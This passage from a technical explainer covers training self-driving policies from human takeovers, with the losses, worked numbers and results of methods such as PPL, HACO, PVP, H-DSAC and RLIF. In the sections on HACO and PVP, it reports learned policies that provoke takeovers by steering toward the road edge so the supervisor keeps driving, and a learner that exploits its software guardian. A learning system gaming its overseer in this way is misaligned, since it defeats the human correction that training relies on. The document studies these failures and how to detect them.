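4. At each step of a takeover, the software stores the person's action aₕ. It also predicts where the policy's action would have taken the car over the next L steps, and records a preference for aₕ over aₚ in the current state and in each predicted one.

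Suppose the car is 15 metres from the cones, travelling at 10 metres per second, when the policy proposes 0 and the person steers −0.4. With L = 4, the software predicts that the car would have been 14, 13, 12 and 11 metres away. It records that −0.4 is better than 0 at all five distances. Because the person steered away, the car never reached the last four positions, but the policy might reach them when it drives alone.

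Training then minimises

loss = −average of log σ(β × [log π(aₕ|s) − log π(aₚ|s)]) − average of log π(aₕ|s)

The first average is over the recorded preferences and the second is over the steps the person drove. π(a|s) measures how likely the policy is to choose action a in state s, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β, which Cai and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two actions.

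If the policy is four times as likely to choose its own action as the person's, the difference in log probabilities is −1.39. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives −0.139, so the preference loss is about 0.76. If training makes the person's action four times as likely instead, the loss falls to about 0.63. The other half of the formula is ordinary imitation, which keeps the policy close to what the person did.

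### Choosing how far to extend it

The software is guessing at these preferences, since nobody asked the person what they would do 11 metres from the cones. Steering −0.4 may be right at 15 metres and still reasonable at 11, but at 5 metres the car may need to brake and steer much harder. If L is too long, the software records preferences for actions the person would no longer choose, but if L is too short, the preferences cover few of the dangerous states the policy is likely to reach.

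Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on how much worse the policy is than the person, up to a constant factor:

performance gap ≲ √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the error left after training. δ_pref measures how much the recorded preferences differ from what the person would have chosen in the predicted states, and it grows with L. δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the policy visits, and it shrinks as L grows. The bound doesn't give the best L, so the researchers found it by experiment. In MetaDrive, success peaked at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. A faster car covers more ground in each step, so it might need a different L.

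### Results with human supervisors

Five students with driving licences supervised training in MetaDrive after practising until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. Each method had 10,000 training steps, and the researchers then tested the policies without a supervisor.

| Method | Steps the person drove | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
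| EnsembleDAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

A PPL session took about 12 minutes. People driving the test routes succeeded 95 percent of the time, while a policy trained by plain imitation on 20,000 human-driven steps never succeeded.

The ranking reflects how quickly the methods learn, which may differ from how well they eventually drive. In its own study, HACO completed 83 percent of its test drives after three times as many training steps. The comparison also puts EIL at a disadvantage, because EIL was designed for a short list of manoeuvres and MetaDrive's steering and acceleration vary continuously.

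Cai and colleagues say that displaying the predicted path greatly reduces the supervisor's mental effort, but they didn't measure that effort. Their results with people also don't separate the benefit of the display from that of the extra preferences.

### Results with neural experts

The experiments that replaced the supervisor with a trained network are more informative on that point. The network took over when the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow. PPL reached 80 percent success after 6,000 steps, 1,200 of them under the network's control. After 10,000 steps, PVP reached 56 percent, IWR 33 percent and EIL 11 percent. The takeover rule was the same for every method that learned from takeovers, so PPL's advantage here must come from how it trained on the data.

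Cai and colleagues then removed parts of the method, again with the neural expert and 10,000 steps:

| What the policy learned from | Test success |
|---|---|
| Corrections and preferences (full PPL) | 81% |
| Corrections only | 42% |
| Copying the expert's action in the predicted states | 36% |
| Preferences only | 4% |

Training the policy to copy the expert's action in the predicted states worked slightly worse than using the corrections alone. Evidently the policy must also be trained to avoid its own action, perhaps because that action is clearly wrong in those states and the expert's is only roughly right. Training on preferences alone was almost useless because nothing kept the policy close to the expert's driving.

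PPL doesn't need a perfect prediction. It reached a 78 percent success rate using a simple formula for the car's motion that assumed all other traffic stood still. In a real car, a prediction based on that assumption would miss a vehicle about to cut in, so the supervisor would have to watch the traffic as well as the predicted path. Cai and colleagues tested PPL only in simulation, and they assume that the expert always gives the best correction.

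### Adding a correction network to an existing policy

PPL changes the driving policy itself. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, leave the existing policy in place and train a smaller network beside it. The network takes in three camera views and the car's recent motion. It outputs the steering, throttle and braking that a person would choose, together with a probability P that a person would need to take over. The car then executes a blend:

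action = P × (predicted human action) + (1 − P) × (existing policy's action)

In one of the recorded corrections, the policy steered −0.16 and the person steered −0.34. If the network reproduced the person's action and output P = 0.5, the car would steer −0.25. Blending makes the change of control smoother, but it can turn two safe actions into a dangerous one. If one action passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their average steers the car into it.

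The training loss has three parts:

loss = 1.0 × action error + 0.8 × braking error + 1.2 × takeover error

The action error is the squared difference from the person's controls. The other two penalise the network for wrongly predicting whether the person would brake or take over. As new corrections arrive, the software updates a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of retraining the network from scratch.

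Shi and colleagues had people use a keyboard to correct the car's errors in eight CARLA towns, mostly at junctions and in turns. Because corrections were scarce, they flipped and rotated the camera images to create more examples. The final dataset had 200,000 frames, with about one frame of human intervention for every four without. Training took 12 hours on two graphics cards, so the policy could not be retrained on this scale between drives.

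LMDrive, which uses a large language model, was the strongest of the three existing policies tested. The driving score combines route completion with a violation score, which is higher when there are fewer violations.

| Routes | Driving score | Route completion | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 27.0 → 35.6 | 46.9% → 54.8% | 0.724 → 0.650 |
| Short | 50.4 → 64.0 | 61.2% → 73.1% | 0.745 → 0.856 |
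| Very short | 52.1 → 72.6 | 64.7% → 79.9% | 0.787 → 0.920 |

On long routes, the driving score rose by 32 percent for LMDrive and by 47 and 32 percent for the other two policies. The gain came from getting further along the routes, though even the improved LMDrive covered little more than half the distance on average. The abstract also reports fewer traffic violations, but on long routes the violation score got worse for all three policies. A car that gets further has more chances to break a rule, so its driving may not have become more dangerous per kilometre.

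The network also needed enough human data to be useful. With human intervention limited to 1,500 frames, LMDrive's driving score on long routes was 26.5, slightly below its score without the network. The score rose to 30.7 with 3,000 frames and 33.9 with 4,500. Shi and colleagues suspect that with too few examples, the network wrongly predicts when a person would take over and so overrides the policy at the wrong times. Training once on a fixed dataset, without collecting new corrections as the policy changed, gave a score of only 12.7. The supervisors' driving experience mattered much less, with scores of 35.6 for experienced drivers and 34.5 for inexperienced ones.

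### How to tell when copying has failed

The easiest failure to spot is when the supervisor has to keep correcting the car in the same place. Suppose the car needed help at a particular bend on eight out of ten drives before retraining and seven out of ten after. To find out why, the team can run the new policy on the stored states from those takeovers and compare its steering with the supervisor's.

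If the person steered −0.4 and the policy still outputs a value close to 0, it hasn't learned the correction. This may be because routine driving examples far outnumber corrections in the training data, in which case giving corrections more weight should help. But if the person reacted to something the policy's sensors don't show, such as a pedestrian's glance, reweighting won't fix the problem.

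If the policy now outputs −0.38 but the takeovers continue, it has learned to recover from danger but not to avoid it. The team should look at the seconds before each takeover. Taking over earlier would help, and so would labeling the steps that led to the takeover as bad.

A policy can also match the recorded corrections well but still drive badly, as the small car did when HG-DAgger training made it weave. Training loss is an especially poor guide. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the loss fell from 0.228 to 0.223 between the 75th and 125th passes through the data, but the share of human interventions that the network predicted correctly also fell, from 61 to 53 percent. To choose which version to keep, the team needs closed-loop tests without a supervisor.

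## Training a policy to value what the human accepts

A policy that copies corrections learns what the person did in each state, but not what happens after an action. Reinforcement learning accounts for delayed effects by estimating how much reward will follow each action. It normally needs a programmed reward, but takeovers can replace it. The software trains a proxy value function Q(s, a), which scores action a in state s based on which actions the person accepted or rejected, and then trains the policy to choose high-scoring actions.

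### HACO's objective, term by term

HACO, the method of Li, Peng and Zhou, trains the policy to maximise

Q(s, a) + αH − Qᵢₙₜ(s, a)

Q is the proxy value, H measures how varied the policy's actions are, α is the weight on H, and Qᵢₙₜ is the expected penalty for future takeovers.

The software learns Q from the steps in which the person overrode the policy. For each one, it minimises

Q(s, aₚ) − Q(s, aₕ)

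where aₚ is the policy's rejected action and aₕ is the person's. Suppose that in front of the cones, driving straight on scores 0.5 and the person's steering to the left scores 0.2. The difference is 0.3, and training reduces it by lowering the first score and raising the second.

This difference has no minimum, so on its own it would push the two scores apart forever. A second loss holds them in place by moving the score of each executed action toward a target computed from the next step:

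target = γ × [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, π(a′|s′) measures how likely that choice is, and γ is 0.99. The formula leaves out the reward but is otherwise ordinary temporal-difference learning, which AIM also uses for its warning score. It carries the person's preferences back to earlier steps, so an early lane change can get a high score because it leads to high-scoring states, even if nobody corrected the car at that point.

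The second term of the objective, αH, keeps the policy exploring. H is log 3, or about 1.10, when a policy chooses among three steering angles with equal probability, but only 0.11 when it chooses one of them 98 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time. The person takes over when the policy tries something dangerous, so the policy mostly explores actions they will tolerate. Li, Peng and Zhou added the term because a policy that explores too little rarely reaches high-scoring states, which leaves few high scores to carry back to earlier states.

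The last term counts the cost of takeovers:

Qᵢₙₜ(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ × Qᵢₙₜ(s′, a′)

C is the cost at the current step. A takeover that has a cost of 1.6 and begins 20 steps (two seconds) from now adds 1.6 × 0.99²⁰, or about 1.31, to the current Qᵢₙₜ. Qᵢₙₜ therefore assigns part of a takeover's cost to these earlier actions.

### What a takeover costs

HACO sets the cost by how far the policy's action pointed away from the person's:

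C = 1 − (aₚ · aₕ) / (|aₚ| × |aₕ|)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for the pedals. A positive pedal number means throttle and a negative one means braking. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so the cost is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the person steers left and brakes, aₕ = (−0.4, −0.3), which has a length of 0.5.

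- In a near-agreement, the policy was already doing much the same, with aₚ = (−0.3, −0.3). The product aₚ · aₕ is 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21, and the length of aₚ is 0.424. The cosine is 0.21 / 0.212 = 0.99, so the cost is 0.01.
- In a sharp disagreement, the policy was accelerating straight ahead, with aₚ = (0, 0.5). The product is −0.15 and the length of aₚ is 0.5. The cosine is −0.15 / 0.25 = −0.6, so the cost is 1.6.

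The second takeover costs the policy 160 times as much as the first.

HACO applies this penalty only on the first step of a takeover, because the action the policy proposed at that step is what made the person step in. A ten-second takeover can therefore be penalized no more than a one-second takeover, and the penalty discourages frequent takeovers more directly than long ones.

The cosine also doesn't depend on how strong an action is. If the policy brakes gently, (0, −0.1), and the person brakes as hard as possible, (0, −1), the cost is 0, even though the difference could determine whether the car stops in time. In that case, only the proxy value can train the policy to brake harder.

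### Two policies that never arrived

Li, Peng and Zhou removed or changed parts of HACO to see what each contributed. They tested every finished policy without a supervisor.

| Version | Test success | Test return | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 83% | 349 | 0.79 |
| No intervention cost | 0% | 85 | 1.07 |
| Constant cost of 1 | 0% | 23 | 0.42 |

The return is MetaDrive's own score, which rises mainly with progress and speed. HACO never uses it in training.

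Without an intervention cost, the policy learned to make the person take over by driving straight at the edge of the road. Q scores an action by how well the person and policy together drive afterward, so an action that provokes a takeover can score well because skilled driving follows it. The difference loss lowers the score of the rejected action during the takeover, but not the scores of the earlier actions that brought the car to the edge.

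Suppose steering toward the edge has a proxy value of 1.2 and an expected intervention cost of 1.3, while staying in the lane has a proxy value of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1. A policy that maximizes proxy value alone would steer toward the edge. Subtracting the cost leaves −0.1 for steering toward the edge and 0.8 for staying in the lane, so the policy would stay in the lane. EGPO's learner exploited its software guardian in the same way when nothing limited the number of interventions.

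The constant cost produced the opposite failure, a car that never moved. When a person takes over late, a constant cost of 1 penalises a policy that is already correcting itself as heavily as one that is still making the mistake. If good and bad actions both seem to lead to penalties, the policy can't learn to drive, and standing still may be the surest way to avoid them. The cosine cost is only about 0.01 when the policy is already steering and braking much as the person wants.

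The stationary car also had the fewest collisions, so a team that looked only at safety would have ranked it first.

Each of the two failed versions was run only once, with one participant. The success rate of full HACO varied by only about 4 points over three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 83 percent to zero. The reasons for the failures are less certain, because Li, Peng and Zhou inferred them from how the policies behaved.

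The cosine cost reduces misplaced penalties but doesn't identify the action that was at fault. If the policy drifted for three seconds and had just started to recover when the person took over, the cost is close to zero, so the drift is barely penalized.

### Learning caution from rescues

Li, Peng and Zhou acknowledge that HACO's policies drive too conservatively compared with ordinary reinforcement learners, because HACO learns to assign higher proxy values to the slow driving that supervisors use in rescues. In tests, HACO reached its destination about as often as SAC, the strongest reinforcement learner in the comparison, but its average return was 349 against SAC's 387, which fits this explanation.

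In a short trial in CARLA, HACO learned far faster than a reinforcement learner, but neither policy could drive reliably in a new town. Li, Peng and Zhou trained HACO in one simulated town for 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, and tested it in another, where it succeeded in 35 percent of drives. The reinforcement learner, trained on 500,000 steps, also succeeded in 35 percent, with nearly seven times as many safety violations.

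A supervisor may also overlook effects that aren't visible from the driver's seat, such as a queue of cars braking behind. *Human as AI Mentor* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth term to HACO's objective to account for these effects. Software predicts how the policy's action would change the average speed of the vehicles behind, and training penalises the disturbance. The prediction assumes that the policy repeats its action for a short time and that the other drivers obey a standard car-following formula. The term brings back some of the hand-written judgement that takeovers were meant to replace.

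### Fixed labels in Proxy Value Propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the scores fixed targets. During a takeover, their method, PVP, labels the person's action +1 and the policy's rejected action −1. The loss for one step is

(Q(s, aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aₚ) + 1)²

With the earlier scores of 0.2 for steering left and 0.5 for driving straight on, this is 0.64 + 2.25 = 2.89. Multiplying out the squares gives

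2 × [Q(s, aₚ) − Q(s, aₕ)] + Q(s, aₕ)² + Q(s, aₚ)² + 2

The bracketed part is HACO's difference loss. The squared terms are new and stop the scores from growing without limit. When Peng, Mo and colleagues removed them, the scores became much larger and accepted actions became harder to tell from rejected ones.

Most of the recorded steps have no label because the person didn't intervene. PVP scores these steps with temporal-difference learning, using the same rule as AIM, so a label of +1 also raises the scores of the actions that lead up to it.

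Peng, Mo and colleagues also tried giving the policy a reward of +1 for every step the person drives, but the policy learned only to misbehave so that the person would keep driving. Rewards add up over time. A hundred human-driven steps at +1 each are worth about 63 after discounting, so the policy earns a high return by provoking a long takeover. PVP's labels don't accumulate this way, because each one fixes the total value of an action at about 1. The reward version also cannot penalise the rejected action, since the car never executed it and nobody knows what would have happened next.

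PVP's formula can still give a high score to a mistake that leads to a takeover. If the policy makes a mistake and the person takes over one step later, the best action in the next state is the person's, with a score of 1. Temporal-difference learning then gives the mistake a target of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and PVP has no separate penalty for interventions to lower it. PVP probably works anyway because the person usually drives for many steps, and at each step PVP labels the policy's proposed action −1. The network then gives low scores to similar actions in similar states, including those just before the takeover.

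### Which parts of PVP matter

In MetaDrive, with a human taking over by keyboard, PVP's policies succeeded in 86 percent of test drives after 40,000 training steps. Without temporal-difference learning, success fell to 22 percent, so labels on the takeover steps alone were not enough. Adding MetaDrive's programmed reward didn't help, and success was 76 percent.

The researchers tested more changes in CARLA:

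| Version of PVP | Test success in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73% |
| Programmed reward added | 47% |
| Human and policy steps not sampled equally | 33% |
| Policy's own driving discarded | 33% |
| HACO's difference loss instead of fixed labels | 27% |
| Random variation in the policy's actions | 20% |

Equal sampling serves the same purpose here as in IWR. Without it, the policy sometimes failed to pull away at the start of a drive, even after the person had demonstrated this several times. Pulling away takes only a few steps, so the buffer held few examples of it. Random variation in the actions made the car oscillate, and participants found it hard to react when it suddenly swerved toward the roadside. HACO depends on this variation to explore, while PVP always executes the action it rates highest.

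The order of the lower rows means little, since the researchers reported how much results varied across repeated runs only for the full method. They also trained and tested in the same town, and in every experiment they reported results for the best saved version of each policy.

HACO succeeded in 83 percent of test drives in its original experiments and 82 percent in a later study by Huang, Sheng and Chen, but in only 14 percent when Peng, Mo and colleagues ran it. The low figure comes from a single session with a keyboard, while the original experiments used a steering wheel. Steering is coarser with a keyboard, which could distort HACO's penalty because it is based on the direction of each correction. The gap between PVP's 86 percent and HACO's 14 percent is therefore poor evidence of how much better PVP is, until someone repeats the comparison with several supervisors and the same controls.

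PVP also needs a competent and attentive supervisor. Peng, Mo and colleagues express this as a bound on the expected number of unacceptable actions during training, counting later ones for less:

S ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

κ is the chance that at any step the policy acts badly and the person fails to step in. ε is the chance that the person's own action is bad, and ψ is the takeover rate. Take κ = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. With a takeover rate of 40 percent, S is at most (0.001 + 0.004) / 0.01 = 0.5, and missed mistakes account for a fifth of that. With a takeover rate of 5 percent, S is at most 0.15, and they account for two-thirds. As takeovers become rarer, the supervisor's attention matters more and their driving skill matters less.

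*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) adds imitation to PVP. The policy still maximises PVP's score, but it also learns to reproduce the person's actions directly, which keeps it close to behaviour it has seen. In MetaDrive, with a trained network as the supervisor, this version needed less intervention than PVP. The researchers also used it to train a four-legged robot and a delivery robot from scratch in the real world in 15 minutes.

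### H-DSAC on a university campus

H-DSAC, from Li, Wang and colleagues, keeps PVP's labels but learns a range of possible values for each action. Its network outputs an average Q and a standard deviation σ. For a label y of +1 or −1, the loss is essentially

(y − Q)² / (2σ²) + log σ

If the person's action has an average score of 0.5, it is 0.5 below its label of +1. The loss is then about 0.61 with σ = 0.25, −0.19 with σ = 0.5 and 0.13 with σ = 1. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so training moves σ toward the usual distance between the labels and the average score.

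This also changes how much each label moves the average, because the move is proportional to the error divided by σ². For an error of 0.5, that ratio is 2 when σ is 0.5 but only 0.5 when σ is 1. If a supervisor sometimes accepts a narrow gap and sometimes takes over, the labels conflict, σ grows and each new label moves the average less. H-DSAC trains the policy on the average score and a bonus for varied actions, so it doesn't discourage actions with uncertain values.

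The simulator results show a modest improvement. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the policies on ten MetaDrive scenarios held out from training:

| Method | Test success | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC | 83% ± 5 | 0.31 ± 0.03 |
| PVP | 80% ± 3 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| DSAC, no human | 77% ± 9 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| IWR | 70% | 4.00 |
| HG-DAgger | 30% | 2.1 |

H-DSAC and PVP differ in success by no more than the variation between runs. They differ more clearly in collisions, though the comparison uses only three runs of each method.

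The more unusual experiment took place on the roads of Tianjin University. The policy received the car's speed and position in the lane, 240 distance measurements derived from the laser scanner, and the next 30 points on its route. It began with no driving skill and at first behaved almost at random. By step 40,000 it could drive straight, though its speed still oscillated. Takeovers rose again near step 50,000, when the researchers added traffic, but by step 80,000 the car could complete the route unaided.

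The reported training time of about two hours is too short for 100,000 steps. At ten steps per second, two hours would cover only 72,000, fewer than the car needed to learn the route. Either training took the full 2 hours 47 minutes or the policy ran at nearly 14 steps per second. A team planning a similar experiment should allow the longer time.

In the tests after training, the car completed the training route. On a second route, it passed an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. This shows that a policy can learn to drive on a real road from takeovers alone, with no programmed reward. How reliable the policy is remains unclear, because the paper doesn't report how many test drives there were or how many takeovers they needed. No other method was trained on the campus, so the experiment can't show whether H-DSAC's additions to PVP improved the driving.

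### Learning only from the start of a takeover

HACO, PVP and H-DSAC all treat the person's action as better than the policy's. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption, because a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed a real problem but hasn't shown a good way to drive. The method gives the policy a reward of −1 for the action just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. An ordinary reinforcement learner then maximises the total reward.

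A takeover 20 steps away has a discounted value of about −0.82, and one 100 steps away has a value of about −0.37. The policy therefore learns to delay takeovers and, where possible, avoid them. The person's driving goes into the replay buffer as experience, but the policy doesn't have to copy it.

RLIF assumes that people are more likely to take over when the policy's action is bad. In its simulated experiments, the supervisor intervenes with a probability of about 95 percent if

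value of the supervisor's action > value of the policy's action + δ

and with a probability of about 5 percent otherwise. The margin δ is how much worse an action must be before the supervisor reacts. The supervisor can judge these values well and still drive badly, much as a passenger can recognise dangerous driving without being a good driver.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot with supervisors of different skill. A score of 100 matches a strong reference policy.

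| Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers on 85% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| about 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

With plenty of corrections, HG-DAgger became only about as good as its supervisor. RLIF reached the reference standard even with a supervisor who scored 20, but only when the timing of the takeovers was informative. When a poor supervisor took over at random times, RLIF also failed.

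A theoretical bound in the paper fits this pattern. Apart from an error term that both methods share, DAgger's shortfall depends on how well the person drives, while RLIF's depends on the better of the person's driving and the standard they judge by. If the best possible score is 100, and a person drives at 60 but judges by the standard of a policy that scores 90, the shortfall is 40 for DAgger and 10 for RLIF.

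Luo and colleagues also used RLIF with a human operator to train a real robot arm, which took 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg and then succeeded every time. They didn't test RLIF on driving. The nearest evidence comes from Xue and colleagues' shared-autonomy method, which uses the same reward and had a 40 percent success rate in MetaDrive.

RLIF's reward can fail in the same way as HACO's constant penalty. Both methods apply a fixed penalty for a takeover, whatever the policy was doing at that moment. A supervisor may have little reason to take over from a car that never moves, except to get it going. When this kind of method is used for driving, the supervisor therefore has to treat needless waiting as a mistake and intervene.

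### Which action should take the blame

RLIF's assumption about when people intervene is convenient for simulation, but it conflicts with Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people correct a robot arm when its progress stalls. The arm's current action was almost equally good whether or not people stepped in, so penalizing only the last action would often miss the cause of the intervention.

The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that intervenes when progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold. Six learning methods ranked in exactly the same order with this supervisor as with real participants. The ranking from a supervisor based on RLIF's rule matched less closely. The test covers only six methods and robot arms, but it is a reason for caution about results from simulated supervisors, which are also used in much of the driving research. In driving, takeovers made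 because the car is dawdling at a junction probably fit the robot-arm pattern best.

Zhu and colleagues also model a takeover as a response to accumulated errors. If a person takes over at step 35 after watching for 30 steps, the errors could lie anywhere from step 5 onward. Discounting spreads some of RLIF's penalty back over those steps, but the last step always receives the largest penalty.

Training can also credit the wrong action. Suppose a policy drifts toward the cones, the person steers around them and the car reaches its destination. Crediting the success to every step would reinforce the drift that made the takeover necessary, as *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) explains for robots. Its method therefore gives the outcome label only to the policy's own steps after the last takeover and trains the policy to imitate the person's steps.

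Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent the same error with two value networks. One learns only from the task's reward. The other adds a bonus for the person's actions but uses the first network to estimate future reward. The bonus therefore raises the value of the correction without raising the value of the mistake before it. This method requires someone to define a reward for completing the task.

An operator's first movements in a takeover can be adjustments rather than corrections. *ROVE* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to wipe a whiteboard and placed the penalty after the short period in which the operator adjusts to the robot's position. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with the other settings unchanged, cut success from 65 to 50 percent. A driver grabbing a steering wheel may need a similar moment to adjust, which matters for HACO because it computes its cost from the first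 step of the takeover. Records from deployed cars have the same timing problem, and there is no supervisor to ask about it.

### Checking for exploitation and wrong blame

A policy that exploits its supervisor can look good during training because the person keeps completing the drives. The clearest sign is a much higher success rate with help than without it. If the car reaches its destination in 90 percent of supervised drives but only 10 percent of unsupervised ones, and takeovers keep happening at the road edge, the team should check whether anything in the objective discourages takeovers.

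The team can detect the problem earlier by checking the proxy values in recorded states from two seconds before each takeover. For each state, they can compare the value of the policy's action with the value of a sensible alternative, such as staying in the lane. If steering toward the edge has the higher value, the value function is rewarding actions that lead to a takeover.

Wrong blame is easier to miss, since it can make the car timid, and a timid car causes few takeovers and few collisions. Measuring average speed, time spent stationary and distance covered in the unsupervised tests will expose it. If these get worse while takeovers fall, reviewers can mark when each mistake began in a sample of takeovers. If mistakes typically began 1.5 seconds before the takeover, a method that blames only the last action is about 15 steps late at ten steps per second.

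## Learning from the takeover records of deployed cars

Deployed cars produce takeovers without anyone running a training session, but engineers have to work out from the recording alone what the car should have done.

### From a takeover to a new policy

The work has six steps:

1. **Record.** The car saves what its sensors detected, what the policy planned and what the driver did.
2. **Filter.** Software discards broken recordings and, ideally, takeovers that reveal nothing about the policy.
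3. **Choose the target.** For each moment in the recording, engineers or software decide which path the policy should have planned.
4. **Train.** The policy learns to plan those paths.
5. **Test.** The new policy drives through situations that the team kept out of training.
6. **Release.** The company sends the new weights to its cars.

Ren and colleagues carried out the first five steps with production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Their filter removed recordings with missing sensor data or a broken path, but it did not assess how well the person drove. This left the 11,162 one-minute segments mentioned earlier, or about 186 hours of driving, with roughly six usable frames per second.

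They say the new policy could reach cars through an over-the-air update, but they report no road test. OpenDriveLab did report one for the Huawei policy described earlier.

The third step is the hardest, because the obvious target, the path the car actually took, is often a bad one.

### Why the recorded path is a flawed target

Ren and colleagues' policy plans six seconds ahead, so each training target is a six-second path. A recorded path that starts two seconds before a takeover contains two seconds of the policy's own driving followed by four seconds of the driver's correction. A policy that copies this path learns to repeat the mistake for two seconds and then fix it.

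On real roads, drivers' corrections can come very late. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 dangerous takeovers in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. After the driver took over, time-to-collision fell below two seconds in 40 percent of them. They chose these cases because they looked dangerous, so the sample shows how bad late corrections can be but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

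The time stamp doesn't show the delay either. When drivers braked or steered, their first action typically came within a tenth of a second of the logged takeover. The delay came before that, while the driver had not yet noticed the problem or was waiting to see what the car would do.

Other takeovers happen when the policy has made no error. About 60 percent of Wang and Zhou's recordings show a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. Many driver-assistance systems can't do these things, so the driver has to. But if the policy is supposed to follow a route, a driver who takes over to turn right may well be correcting an error.

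The best evidence on why drivers take over comes from asking them. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent test cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting. The cars controlled their own speed but not the steering. After each intervention, the driver recorded a voice note explaining it. The 17 drivers in the final dataset intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes.

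With each driver weighted equally, 53.7 percent of the interventions reflected personal preference. Another 27.7 percent involved traffic situations that the system wasn't built to handle, such as giving way, and 12.3 percent corrected wrong sensor or map data. The most common preference was for a different speed on a straight road, usually one above the legal limit, so a policy that copied those interventions would learn to speed.

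Drivers also disagreed about when to brake. Six of the 17 made more than 80 percent of the interventions to brake later for a lower speed limit, while most of the others seemed content with the car's timing. The percentages would differ for a policy that also steers, but they show that a large share of takeovers can be unrelated to safety.

Some drivers take over before the car finishes what it is doing, so the recording can't show whether they needed to. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, found that people stepped in before a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or unsafe or did not trust the car. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) attributes more than 80 percent of reported test disengagements to professional test drivers, who also acted out of discomfort or as a precaution.

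### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues deal with late reactions by moving the driver's correction forward in time. Let p(s) be the car's recorded position s seconds from now. A path shifted by Δ seconds is

shifted position after s seconds = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

The software skips the first Δ seconds of the recording and moves the rest back so that it starts at the car's current position. It makes five versions, with Δ set to 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds.

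Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second toward a stopped van 32 metres ahead, and the policy doesn't slow down. After two seconds, the driver brakes at 5 m/s². The car has covered 20 metres by then and needs another 10 to stop, so it stops 2 metres from the van. If the braking is shifted one second earlier, it starts after 10 metres and the car stops 12 metres from the van.

The shift makes the braking earlier but no gentler, whereas a driver who had reacted one second sooner could have braked at only 2.5 m/s² and still stopped 2 metres from the van. The longest shift is worse because it skips the first half-second of braking, so the path starts at 7.5 m/s and ends after 5.6 metres. The real car is still travelling at 10 m/s and would have to brake at almost 9 m/s² to stop in that distance, which is close to the limit on a dry road. It would also stop 26 metres short of the van.

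Ren and colleagues reject a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees. The 2.5-second shift in this example would pass. A car that starts turning a second early may also leave the road before it reaches the bend, as some of the shifted paths did at a junction and on a curved ramp.

The software therefore creates alternatives by taking the policy's 32 planned paths and making three random variations of each, stretching or shrinking the path lengthways and sideways. Shrinking a path lengthways by 20 percent, for instance, gives a slower version of the same manoeuvre. The planned paths and their variations total 128, and the recorded path and the five shifted ones bring the number of candidates to 134. If the takeover was unnecessary, the best candidate may be one the policy had already planned.

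### Scoring the candidates

A second neural network, the scorer, gives each candidate a score based on the scene around the car. It learns from two kinds of evidence.

The first is ordinary driving, together with the human driving after each takeover. Here training raises the score of whichever candidate lies closest to the path the car took. The second is the six seconds before each takeover. There, training lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the others, using the loss

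log(1 + e^(r − m))

where r is the recorded path's score and m is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. If r is 1 and m is 0, the loss is 1.31. If r drops to −1, the loss falls to 0.31.

This loss doesn't single out any alternative as the right one, which is sensible because the car didn't carry them out and nobody knows how they would have ended. The loss also suits both kinds of flawed takeover, since the recorded path contains either a late correction or an unnecessary one. It is a poor fit only when the driver took over at the right moment and drove well.

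To limit the damage from a poor score, the software replaces a recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of training batches, it replaced about 34 percent of the recorded paths in that window. The policy then trains on the mixture of recorded and replacement paths, with most of its network frozen, and doesn't need the scorer when it runs in the car.

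Ren and colleagues tested the scorer on 154 recorded drives without takeovers. Over six seconds, the paths it chose averaged 1.56 metres from the human's path, compared with 3.76 metres for hand-written rules and 0.33 metres for the best available candidate. This test is weak evidence of how well the scorer chooses just before a takeover, and only those choices affect the training targets.

### What the new targets achieved

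For the closed-loop test, Ren and colleagues rebuilt scenes from takeovers they had kept out of training. Software rendered what the cameras and laser scanner would detect from wherever the policy drove the car. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of successful drives:

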